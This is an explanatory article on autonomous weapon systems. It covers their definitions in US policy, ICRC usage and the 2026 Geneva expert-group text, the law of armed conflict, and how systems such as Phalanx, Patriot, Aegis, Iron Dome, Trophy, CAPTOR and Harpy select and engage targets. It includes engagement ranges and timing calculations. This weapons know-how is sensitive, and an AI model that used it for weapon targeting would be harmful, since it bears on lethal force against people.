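# Weapons that select and attack targets without remote control: their lawful use and the ethical dispute over them

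## What these weapons are and what "lawfully used" means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The best known is probably Phalanx, a ship-mounted, radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it since, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). When the crew switches the gun to automatic, it searches the sky, evaluates what its radar finds, tracks a threat, fires, and checks whether the threat is gone, all without any action by an operator.

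An officer chose to turn on the automatic mode at that place and for that period, but nobody aboard chose the particular missile that the gun destroyed. The officer's act is called activation, and firing at a given target is called an engagement. Most of the argument about these weapons concerns what may happen between activation and engagement.

With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a human pilot watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile, sometimes from another continent. The drone may fly itself for most of the route. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that works to uphold the law of war, the ability to navigate or to lock on to a target that someone has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous.

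Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data and passes suggested targets to analysts. It applies no force itself, and a person makes at least one decision before any strike, though Sari notes that with some tools the person does little more than confirm the recommendation. Some participants in the debate argue that such software raises the same concerns as autonomous weapons, but the wording that states were negotiating in Geneva did not cover it, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

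### The main definitions

The United States has had an official definition of autonomous weapon systems since 2012. The current one is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It covers systems that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the text printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the definition includes operator-supervised systems, which people can watch and override while they run. A Phalanx that a sailor can stop is therefore still autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 revision dropped "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the change has little practical effect.

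The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An example is an anti-ship missile that a crew fires at one frigate and that steers itself at the end of its flight. The category depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a missile that strays onto the wrong ship has failed but is still semi-autonomous. These terms cause confusion even in the Pentagon's own debates. An update of the directive is pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems.

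The ICRC's definition is close to the American one but more detailed about the mechanism. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the use of force whenever they detect something that matches a target profile, a stored pattern such as a radar signature, shape, speed or weight. The user therefore does not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. The weapon may be crude and need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC applies this definition to close-in guns like Phalanx, active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at tanks, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area looking for a target) and mines.

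Sari would exclude mines because, in his view, a mine just reacts to whatever presses or approaches it and chooses nothing. States at Geneva have also mostly treated mines as a matter for an older agreement, the amended mines protocol of 1996. The disagreement is partly about the word "select", because selection involves two steps. People fix the category of target in advance, and the weapon finds members of that category. Depending on which step one focuses on, one can describe the weapon as selecting the target or as sharing the selection with people.

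The newest definition comes from the Geneva expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. The report is not binding, but it is the furthest the convention's 128 states parties had got, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described it as a possible opening to treaty negotiations. Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group preferred to call a characterization. Its final wording appears in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", all "without intervention by a human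 being operating the system", and it must engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life".

Before the adoption, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read into the record how the group understood these words. According to the United Nations transcript, "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement. The system's intended purpose and main function are irrelevant, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. On the chair's reading, a gun built to stop missiles falls under paragraph 25 if it can also bring down a crewed aircraft, because it can then kill. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this reading is much too broad, since even a system that only ever shoots at objects can kill someone when the wreckage lands on a town.

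Under the chair's other understanding, paragraph 25 does not cover a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or the "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. Specifying only a class of targets is not enough. An officer who sends munitions against a tank company that scouts have just found has determined the group. If the same officer sends the same munitions into a valley to look for any tank of a certain type, the weapon selects which tanks to hit, and paragraph 25 applies.

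The two understandings fit together less neatly than the chair suggested. Capability is a property of the hardware and stays the same whatever order an officer gives, but the exclusion depends on that order, so the same munition can fall within the characterization under one order and outside it under another. This is workable if the aim is to regulate uses, but it is harder for anyone who has to decide, years earlier, whether a weapon still being designed belongs to the regulated kind.

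In 2025 the draft used only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described the possible addition of "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the week. Each function that the characterization requires gives states another way to deny that a weapon meets it. A state could argue, for example, that a weapon doesn't identify targets if people loaded the target profile. When "identify" returned in December 2025, a sub-paragraph came with it, and the chair's statement resolves most of this problem because a weapon stays within the characterization even if people fixed the set of potential targets or their characteristics beforehand.

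The phrase "operating together" was a late change. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of that December, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari argues that the older wording set a clearer boundary. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally part of the weapon. The new wording is looser, and in a network of many sensors and launchers the boundary may shift from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon could then need a weapons review, the legal check that some states must make before they field a new weapon. The chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

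The word "lethal" survived, although one delegation objected in a debate transcribed by the United Nations that it has no basis in the law of armed conflict. Neither the American definition nor the ICRC's depends on the word. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) nevertheless called the draft of paragraph 25 a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to narrow it. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is only descriptive and leaves future definitions open.

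### Why the breadth is in dispute

Under any of these definitions, a good deal of old equipment is autonomous. The test is whether the weapon itself picks the individual target, and a simple sensor with a stored pattern, or even a purely mechanical device, can do that. Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard view" and list anti-radiation missiles (which home on radar emissions), missile interceptors and landmines among the weapons it covers. They add that a literal reader would also have to include combat dogs, the incendiary bats that Americans experimented with in the Second World War, and possibly soldiers.

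The more serious complaint is practical: it is hard to write one rule for a category that holds both a ship's gun and a weapon that hunts individual people. A ban on everything in the category would deprive navies of a defence they have relied on for forty years, and hardly any government would sign it. This makes it attractive to reserve the word "autonomous" for more advanced systems. British doctrine did so in 2017, requiring an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". In 2018 the United Kingdom told the Geneva meeting that a gun like Phalanx detects targets by parameters that people have set, but does not select them by its own reasoning. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another narrow definition in 2022, in which an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to reach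 a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so.

Lundgren and Wood have two good objections. First, the British definition allowed the government to announce that it neither had nor wanted fully autonomous weapons, which was true mostly because of the definition. Later British doctrine is less strict. Second, if a weapon must by definition be able to rewrite its own rules, no state could test it well enough to field it legally, so starting from that definition settles the question of a ban before any discussion. The British position on Phalanx is also hard to reconcile with what the gun does, since it evaluates threats and fires without help from the crew.

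They propose keeping the broad definition as a base and adding whatever matters for the purpose at hand, such as whether the weapon targets people or learns in use. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the label "autonomous" as a judgment of the weapon. Calling Phalanx autonomous means that the gun itself selects which missile to shoot at, and leaves open whether it is dangerous or wrong.

### The rules that apply

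International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has few rules specifically about autonomous weapons other than mines. Its general rules still apply to them, as the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reaffirmed in 2019. These rules also cover defensive weapons, because the law defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", which includes shooting down a missile with a ship's gun.

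Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A submarine may torpedo an enemy frigate, but not a passenger ferry on the same route.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose a missile is approaching a warship in harbour, and there are blocks of flats beyond it in the line of fire. The missile is a lawful target, and shooting it down may save the crew, but the captain still has to consider where the gun's shells and the wreckage will land.

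Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions beforehand. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and take feasible care to spare civilians. Near a civilian air route, that could mean checking the scheduled flights and limiting the sector in which the gun may fire by itself, or leaving the automatic mode off if neither is possible.

Some things, such as warships, missiles and military radars, are military objectives by nature and will almost certainly remain so an hour after an officer activates a weapon. Others become military objectives through use. A farmer's truck is a lawful target while it carries ammunition, but generally stops being one once the ammunition is gone and no one intends to use it that way again. Its shape and heat signature don't change, so it matches a weapon's stored target profile equally well whether or not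 it is a lawful target. The ICRC concludes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against anything that is not military by nature. This is the ICRC's interpretation of the rules, not treaty text, and other interpretations exist.

Under the Martens clause, people in war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even if no specific treaty rule covers their case. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and versions of it appear in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Opponents of autonomous weapons rely heavily on it. Some lawyers think it can make a weapon unlawful by itself, while others think it only restates that custom still binds states when a treaty has a gap.

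### Unlawful weapons, unlawful uses and "lawfully used"

A weapon can be unlawful in itself. States have banned some by name, including chemical and biological weapons and lasers designed to blind. A general rule also forbids any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The test is whether users can do both in the normal or expected circumstances of the weapon's use. The ICRC thinks weapons that keep learning after activation would probably fail this test, because users cannot foresee what the weapons will do.

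A lawful weapon can be used unlawfully, and this is far more common than a weapon being unlawful in itself. A rifle is still a lawful weapon even though a soldier can shoot a prisoner with it. In the same way, a ship's gun may be lawful in the open sea, but using its automatic mode under a crowded air corridor may be indefensible. Whether a use is lawful has to be judged separately for each attack.

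The general rule refers to a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023) reported that lawyers disagree over how specific that objective must be when a weapon works from a target profile. Some accept a class of targets, such as enemy radars of a certain type within an area. If the phrase meant one identified radar, a munition that searches for radars could hardly ever comply. States that field such munitions evidently assume the broader reading.

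A type of autonomous weapon has been "lawfully used" if no rule bans the type as such and states have used it openly under the law of armed conflict. This is easy to show for Phalanx, which more than twenty navies and other forces openly possess. It is not true of anti-personnel mines in most of the world, because most states have joined a treaty that bans them.

A weapon described as "lawfully used" may still have been used unlawfully at times. If a gun of a permitted type fired on the wrong aircraft, whether its crew broke the law depends on what they knew and what they did to prevent it. According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically aimed autonomous weapons only at objects that are military by nature, mostly where no civilians were present, and nearly always with an operator who could step in. It names mines as the major exception and calls their consequences unacceptable. Forty years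 of shooting at missiles over the sea is decent evidence that states accept autonomous weapons under those conditions, but it provides very little evidence about a weapon that searches for and attacks trucks on the edge of a town.

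## How defensive systems detect and fire at incoming threats

The Phalanx gun is a warship's last defence and covers only the final few kilometres of an attack's approach. Fighters, long-range missiles and jamming are supposed to stop the attack much farther out. Other systems protect a city, an airfield or a single tank, but work through much the same steps.

### The cycle of a Phalanx gun

The Phalanx system carries a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a single mount. The search radar scans the sky and filters out echoes from stationary objects, such as a coastline. *Description for Phalanx*, on the online naval gun reference NavWeaps, reports that in trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 the system picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands, even under heavy jamming.

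An echo that appears in several sweeps becomes a track, with a position, a speed and a heading. The computer then evaluates the threat mostly by checking whether the object is coming closer, whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit, and whether it could still turn sharply enough to hit the ship. Unlike larger air defence systems, Phalanx does not check whether aircraft transmit a friendly identification code. An airliner cruising past at altitude will normally not be classed as a threat, but a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship may be, which is why captains have often been wary of the automatic mode.

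The Block 1 version, in service since 1988, ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600 metres. The tracking radar follows the most urgent one while the mount turns. On the newest version, the mount turns half a circle in about two seconds.

The gun has to aim well ahead of the missile. Its rounds leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres a second and take roughly a second and a half to reach the limit of its effective range, about 1,490 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time, so the gun must fire when the missile is almost two kilometres away to hit it at that limit. For a missile flying at 900 metres a second, the distance is nearly three kilometres. The radar also tracks the rounds, and the computer corrects the aim until the stream meets the missile, a method that Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls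 closed-loop spotting.

According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550 rounds, so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds. Kill assessment, in which the computer checks whether the target is still coming, therefore matters for ammunition as well as safety. If the target is no longer coming, the computer stops firing and turns to the next one. Even a hit may not save the ship, because a missile that breaks up a few hundred metres away can still hit it with fragments. The Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that performs all these steps by itself, but this seems overstated, since Sari lists the Dutch Goalkeeper among similar systems.

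The crew does most of its work before an engagement. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course, describes an automatic mode and a manual mode, in which the computer does everything up to recommending fire and an operator fires the gun. An override lets the operator break off an engagement, and in stand-by the gun does not fire. Operators can also adjust the speed limits for classifying an object as a threat.

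On later versions, one sailor at a monitoring panel may be enough to watch the gun, though changing the ammunition takes at least two more. According to Navy figures cited by NavWeaps, the gun was available only 72 to 81 per cent of the time from 1997 to 1999, so a captain could not assume that it would work.

### How much time there is

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the water to stay below the radar's horizon. Because the Earth curves, a radar at a height of h1 metres can detect an object at h2 metres only within about 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2) kilometres. The factor would be 3.57 if radio waves travelled in straight lines, but the lower atmosphere bends them slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is.

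A missile flying 5 metres above the water comes into view of a radar mounted at 15 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The table gives the time left before impact for a missile flying just below the speed of sound and for one at nearly three times that speed.

| Distance from the ship | What happens there | At 300 m/s | At 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | Missile rises above the radar horizon | 84 seconds | 28 seconds |
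| 9.1 km | Phalanx ranks the threats | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 3.6 km | Phalanx engages | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1.5 km | Limit of the gun's effective range | 5 seconds | under 2 seconds |

These are best cases because they assume that the radar detects a small object among the waves as soon as it clears the horizon. Mounting the radar at 30 metres instead of 15 would extend its detection range by nearly seven kilometres, which would give 22 more seconds against the slower missile and 7 more against the faster one.

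A trained crew that expects an attack can probably deal with one slow missile by hand, but several arriving together are much harder. Suppose eight slow missiles come over the horizon at once, and an officer needs ten seconds for each one to look at the track, rule out a friendly aircraft and approve the shot. If the gun has to engage at 3.6 kilometres, the officer has 72 seconds, enough time for seven. The faster missiles would leave 24 seconds, enough for two. A second officer would help if the two never worked on the same missile, but every miss puts a target back in the queue. The officer could also approve firing at the whole raid with one order, which is very nearly what switching on the automatic mode does.

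### Patriot and Aegis

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, likewise describes the automatic modes of two larger American systems as a way to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators.

Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the US Army introduced in the 1980s, has separate settings for identifying a target and for engaging it. Identification can be manual or automatic, and engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic. With manual identification and semi-automatic engagement, soldiers decide what each track is and whether to fire at it. With both on automatic, the software identifies targets and fires at them, and the soldiers can only stop it. In its original form, a Patriot battalion had up to 192 missiles ready to fire, far more than a few operators could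 release one by one during a short raid.

Aegis links the radar, computers and weapons of US cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill" and able to track more than 100 targets. Its operators can still decide for themselves whether to engage. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command, the computers merge data from many sensors into one track file, and an operator then selects the weapon.

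The crew can automate more of the sequence in advance by writing what the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each one defines a set of conditions and the action the system takes automatically when a target meets them. An invented example might tell the system to engage anything that flies below 50 metres at more than 250 metres a second, approaches the ship from the north and sends no friendly code. This gives officers much finer control than a simple on-off switch, but they have to anticipate the attack, and the system will still treat a track as a target if it meets all four conditions for an innocent reason.

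US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, which do not carry Aegis, can have a related system, the Ship Self-Defense System. According to the Navy training pages titled *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System either shows operators a recommended engagement or, in automatic mode, selects and carries out a combination of firing weapons, jamming the incoming missile's radar and launching decoys.

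The time limits also affect the chain of command. A ship defending against ballistic missiles may have "mere seconds" in which it can engage, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control*. The Navy therefore favours command by negation, in which a ship's officers act on their own authority unless a superior objects. An operator-supervised weapon extends this arrangement to a machine, which can fire unless its operator intervenes.

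Work stresses that both systems can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 after misclassifying them as missiles, so even with this ability a crew may not take control in time.

### Rockets, shells and grenades

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends towns against short-range rockets, but it lets many of them land without trying to intercept them. Once an unguided rocket's motor has burned out, only gravity and the air shape its path. A computer can therefore use radar tracking from the early part of the flight to calculate the rest of the path, including where the rocket will land.

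Without air resistance, a rocket would travel a distance of v² × sin(2θ) / g, where v is its speed at launch, θ the angle at which it climbs and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A rocket launched at 300 metres a second and 45 degrees would land 9.2 kilometres away after 43 seconds. An error of one per cent in the measured speed would shift the predicted landing point by about 180 metres, or two per cent of the distance. Air resistance shortens the real flight and makes the calculation harder. The computer can therefore predict only the area where the rocket will land, but that area shrinks as the radar takes more measurements.

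The battery's control unit compares the rocket's predicted landing area with a map of the places it protects. If the rocket is heading for open ground or the sea, the battery doesn't fire. If it is heading for houses, the battery can launch an interceptor, which steers towards the rocket and explodes beside it. Ignoring rockets that will land harmlessly saves interceptors, which cost far more than the rockets and can run out during a long barrage.

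People mark the protected areas on the map beforehand, so they decide which ground counts as empty well before any particular rocket is fired. Deptula notes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that Iron Dome has "a completely autonomous defensive mode". A crew can also keep the launch decision for itself, which is feasible with 43 seconds of flight and only a few rockets. In a barrage of dozens, decisions again queue up for the officer.

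Armies also use guns against rockets and mortar shells. In 2004 the US Army's chief of staff asked for a better way to defend troops in Iraq, and the first two land-based Phalanx systems arrived there in May 2005. According to NavWeaps, separate radars detect the incoming round and work out where it came from, strobe lights warn people to take cover, and the gun opens fire. One type of its ammunition takes 3.69 seconds to travel 2,000 metres. A mortar shell falling at 200 metres a second covers more than 700 metres in that time, so the gun must aim at the shell's predicted position, as it does with targets at sea.

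The naval gun fires solid metal darts, but the land version fires explosive bullets that self-destruct, because rounds that miss could fall on people. The original plan also included sending a Hunter drone with a guided weapon to kill whoever had fired the mortar, which is a very different kind of attack from shooting at a shell.

Germany's Mantis does a similar job with six automated gun turrets around a base. *Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016) states that guns of this type and Phalanx can fire within seconds of detecting a target, once somebody has activated the mode that allows it. Haider and Catarrasi, who worked at a NATO-affiliated air power centre, described a common understanding within the alliance that lethal weapons should not have autonomous capabilities. They thought the guns had "almost" reached that limit, but the guns already counted as autonomous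 under the American definition in force since 2012.

Tank defences have the least time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 200 metres a second covers 100 metres in half a second, and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button after seeing a flash. The Soviet Union fitted an active protection system called Drozd to some naval infantry tanks in the early 1980s. Israel's Trophy, which Israeli tanks have carried in combat since 2011, uses small radars around the turret. When they detect a projectile, a computer calculates whether it will hit the vehicle and, if so, where to intercept it. A launcher on the side facing the projectile then fires a burst of metal pellets that wrecks the warhead a short distance from the armour.

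The tank's crew cannot approve each shot or, in practice, stop one. They can only decide whether to have the system on. The pellets endanger soldiers walking beside the tank, so the commander sometimes has a reason to switch the system off.

### Two warships that did not fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which was on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in partly redacted form, includes a minute-by-minute account.

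The crew had known about the aircraft for nearly an hour. Sharp's team found that the officer in charge of the ship's defence thought it was unlikely to attack. At about 9.03 pm a sailor asked permission to radio a warning, and the officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, but nobody in the control room noticed at first. The officer saw the turn at about 9.07, roughly when the first missile left the aircraft. That missile struck at 9.09 and the second 20 to 30 seconds later.

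The ship's Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 8.50 and was still away. The gun had an intermittent fault, later traced to a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. Some of them wrongly believed they could fire it for training only in approved gunnery areas.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the gun normally stayed in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The inquiry contradicted him about that evening, finding that the gun was in stand-by, but it would not have fired in manual mode either with nobody at the panel.

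An automatic gun might not have saved the ship. Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel replied in a published letter that the radars and electronics had not worked as advertised, according to the newspaper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The investigation also found that the ship held its course throughout instead of turning to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The missiles came in about 30 degrees off the port bow, so the gun might have had no clear shot in any mode.

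On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired a radar-guided missile from the shore at the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut, killing four of its crew. Accounts of why the ship's defences were off changed over the following months. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that, a day after the strike, the navy said it had deliberately not activated the automatic interception system because many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. An investigation that Globes (2006) described the following week blamed missing intelligence. Nobody had told the ships to expect anti-ship missiles, so their systems were in stand-by, and the operators had 20 seconds to recognise an attack. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would take 53 seconds to cover the 16 kilometres from the shore to the ship, so more than half of that time had presumably passed before the operators had anything to recognise.

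A panel under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had switched off the ship's Barak defensive missiles an hour before the strike without telling the captain, according to The Jerusalem Post. The panel also heard that military intelligence had warned the navy in 2003 about missiles like the one that hit the ship. Katz reported in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* that the electronics officer who had switched the system off lost his post and could no longer serve on ships. The captain received a reprimand.

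The navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, argued that the strike could not have been prevented even with everything working. Instruments on two other ships had detected the missile, but their crews mistook it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. This is a fair defence of the crew's judgment but a weaker argument about an automatic system, which can respond without anyone believing that a missile is coming. But if people watching the screens could not tell the missile from the jets, the navy's first explanation for leaving the system off looks quite reasonable.

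Both cases show that leaving a defensive system off can lead to deaths. They are poor evidence of how often it does, because a captain who leaves the gun off usually encounters no missile, and nobody holds an inquiry when that happens.

### Who has these systems and where they have fired

Manufacturers had built about 900 Phalanx guns by February 2007, according to NavWeaps. SIPRI's 2017 survey, the broadest, found that at least 89 states owned automatic air defence systems. Many of those systems, like Patriot, can also run with a person approving each launch.

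The systems have been used heavily since late 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea. American destroyers used long-range interceptors to stop most of the missiles and drones that threatened them. On 30 January 2024, one cruise missile got within about a mile of USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At 300 metres a second, a missile would cover that distance in a little over five seconds. A sailor can fire the Phalanx by hand but would have had very little time to do so, though the interception alone does not prove that the gun was in automatic mode.

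In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in one night. American Aegis destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean shot down several of the ballistic missiles, and Israel and other states intercepted most of the rest. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the large American air base in Qatar. Patriot crews shot down 13 by the American count, and the Pentagon later confirmed that one had hit the base.

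## How torpedoes, mines and loitering munitions find their own targets

Torpedoes, mines and loitering munitions work far from the people who launch them, often where nobody can see what they are about to hit, so nearly all the limits on them must be set before launch. A Phalanx gun, by contrast, stays on its ship, near people who can switch it off, and fires only at things that come towards it.

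The target profile that triggers the attack may be as crude as a minimum change in a magnetic field or as detailed as a library of radar signals. People also limit where and how long the weapon can search.

The time limit matters because targets move. If a ship can sail at speed v and a missile arrives after time t, the ship may be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². A ship sailing at 30 knots covers about 28 kilometres in half an hour, so the circle measures about 2,400 square kilometres, and after an hour it is four times as large.

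The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s had to find ships that could move while it was in flight. As Work describes it, the crew fired along a bearing at an estimated distance, and if the missile's radar found nothing there, the missile searched the area that the ship could have reached. Work classes it as autonomous. The crew had a particular ship in mind, but in busy waters the missile might have found a different one. The Navy never used it in combat and has since retired it.

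Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list the tasks that a machine can take over in an attack, from detecting an object to timing the explosion. They argue that "autonomous" means little until one names the task. For the weapons described here, the task that matters is choosing the particular target. If a person chooses it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. In other cases a person chooses only the category of target, and the weapon selects the particular one. Several of the weapons can be used either way.

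### Mines at sea

The oldest naval mines exploded when a ship struck them. Influence mines, which date from the end of the First World War, explode without contact. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, propellers make noise, and a moving ship lowers the water pressure beneath it. The mine measures one or more of these effects and explodes when the readings resemble those of a passing ship. Some mines also count ships and let the first few go by, so a channel may still be dangerous after a minesweeper has passed through it.

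Such a profile can distinguish a large ship from a small one, but hardly a warship from a cargo ship of the same size. In the Second World War, American aircraft dropped more than 12,000 mines in Japan's shipping routes and harbour approaches. The mines sank 650 ships, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command. The aircrews chose where to drop the mines, and any ship there that could set one off became a target.

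CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, had a much narrower target profile. It was a torpedo in an anchored capsule that aircraft or submarines laid in deep water. The weapons database Military Periscope reports that the capsule held a library of acoustic signatures. When its sonar picked up a sound that matched a hostile submarine, the capsule released the torpedo, which homed on the submarine. StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2015) gives the torpedo an effective range of seven kilometres, so one mine could cover about 150 square kilometres.

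The CAPTOR mine did not respond to surface ships. It could distinguish friendly submarines from hostile ones by their acoustic signatures, according to *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by the VP-4 Association, a group of veterans of a US Navy patrol squadron. Work adds that friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were and kept away.

The CAPTOR mine compared sounds with a library and sent a torpedo after a match, much as later loitering munitions match radar signals and attack the source. A person chose only the category of target, possibly months before any submarine arrived. This makes CAPTOR a difficult case for Sari's view that mines are not autonomous weapons.

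### Homing torpedoes

In May 1943 Allied aircraft began to attack German submarines with an American torpedo called Fido. Hydrophones, or underwater microphones, around its middle picked up the noise of the submarine's propellers, and the torpedo turned towards the side where the noise was louder. The aircrew had usually just watched the submarine dive, so a person had picked the target, and Work treats Fido as an early semi-autonomous weapon.

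Germany's T5 torpedo, in use from September 1943, homed on the propeller noise of escort ships. Because it could only follow noise, it could turn back on the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing.

The next torpedoes ran for longer. NavWeaps lists a small American model that sent out sound pulses and steered by the echoes. It could run 8,800 metres at 12 knots, for about 24 minutes. Another, in service from 1949, could run 13,710 metres at 27 knots, for about 16 minutes. In that time, a ship the firing crew never considered could come within the torpedo's reach.

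Homing weapons generally cannot be called back. In *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, Lipton (2023) quotes former Pentagon official Paul Scharre comparing them to a dog that police send after a suspect. Many modern torpedoes are an exception because they trail a thin wire back to the submarine, and the crew can steer the torpedo or shut it down until the wire breaks. Britain's Spearfish works this way but, according to Deptula, also has an automated mode.

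### Missiles that home on radar

Aircraft have carried anti-radiation missiles since the 1960s. A radar's crew can switch the radar off, which leaves a simple missile with no signal to follow, but newer types can continue towards the radar's last known position. In April 1999 a missile that a NATO aircraft had fired at a Yugoslav radar hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria.

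A pilot normally fires at one radar that the aircraft's instruments have already located. Sari gives the American HARM missile as the standard example and says it only refines its aim at a target someone has chosen. However, he accepts that the same missile becomes autonomous if the crew widens the settings so that it may attack any radar of a certain type within an area, because the crew then chooses a category of target. The missile flies for only minutes, which limits how far it can search.

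### Munitions that search for a vehicle beneath them

The American CBU-105 is a bomb that steers itself to a group of vehicles and then releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet spins as it flies, so its infrared and laser sensors sweep the ground below. If they detect the heat and outline of a vehicle, the skeet fires a metal slug down into it. The United States first deployed the bomb in 1999 and used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

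Work states that one bomb can cover 1,500 by 500 feet, about seven hectares. He also says that releasing the skeets from higher up spreads them over 15 acres, which is only six hectares, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Either way, the area is small, and the search lasts well under a minute.

The aircrew chooses a group of vehicles, and each skeet selects a target within it. The Pentagon therefore calls the bomb semi-autonomous, while the ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's label depends on the crew having found a real group of enemy vehicles. If a farmer's lorry with a hot engine is driving among the tanks, nobody can stop the skeets from attacking it once they are in the air. Some artillery shells work similarly but carry only two munitions each, and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions allows certain designs of this kind.

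### The Harpy

An anti-radiation missile has minutes to find a signal, but a loitering munition can wait for a crew to switch its radar back on. Israel had great success against air defences in Lebanon in 1982 by combining decoy drones with anti-radiation missiles. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), this experience led to the Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target.

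Before launching a Harpy, the operators program a route and a search area, load a library of signals from known hostile air-defence radars, and set how close a match must be. The Harpy flies to the area, circles, and compares every radar signal it receives with the library. If one matches, it dives at the source. If the signal stops before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack. It can also attack a lower-priority type of radar when it finds none of the first type.

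According to figures Sari cites, the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles after launch. SIPRI reports that a newer version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours.

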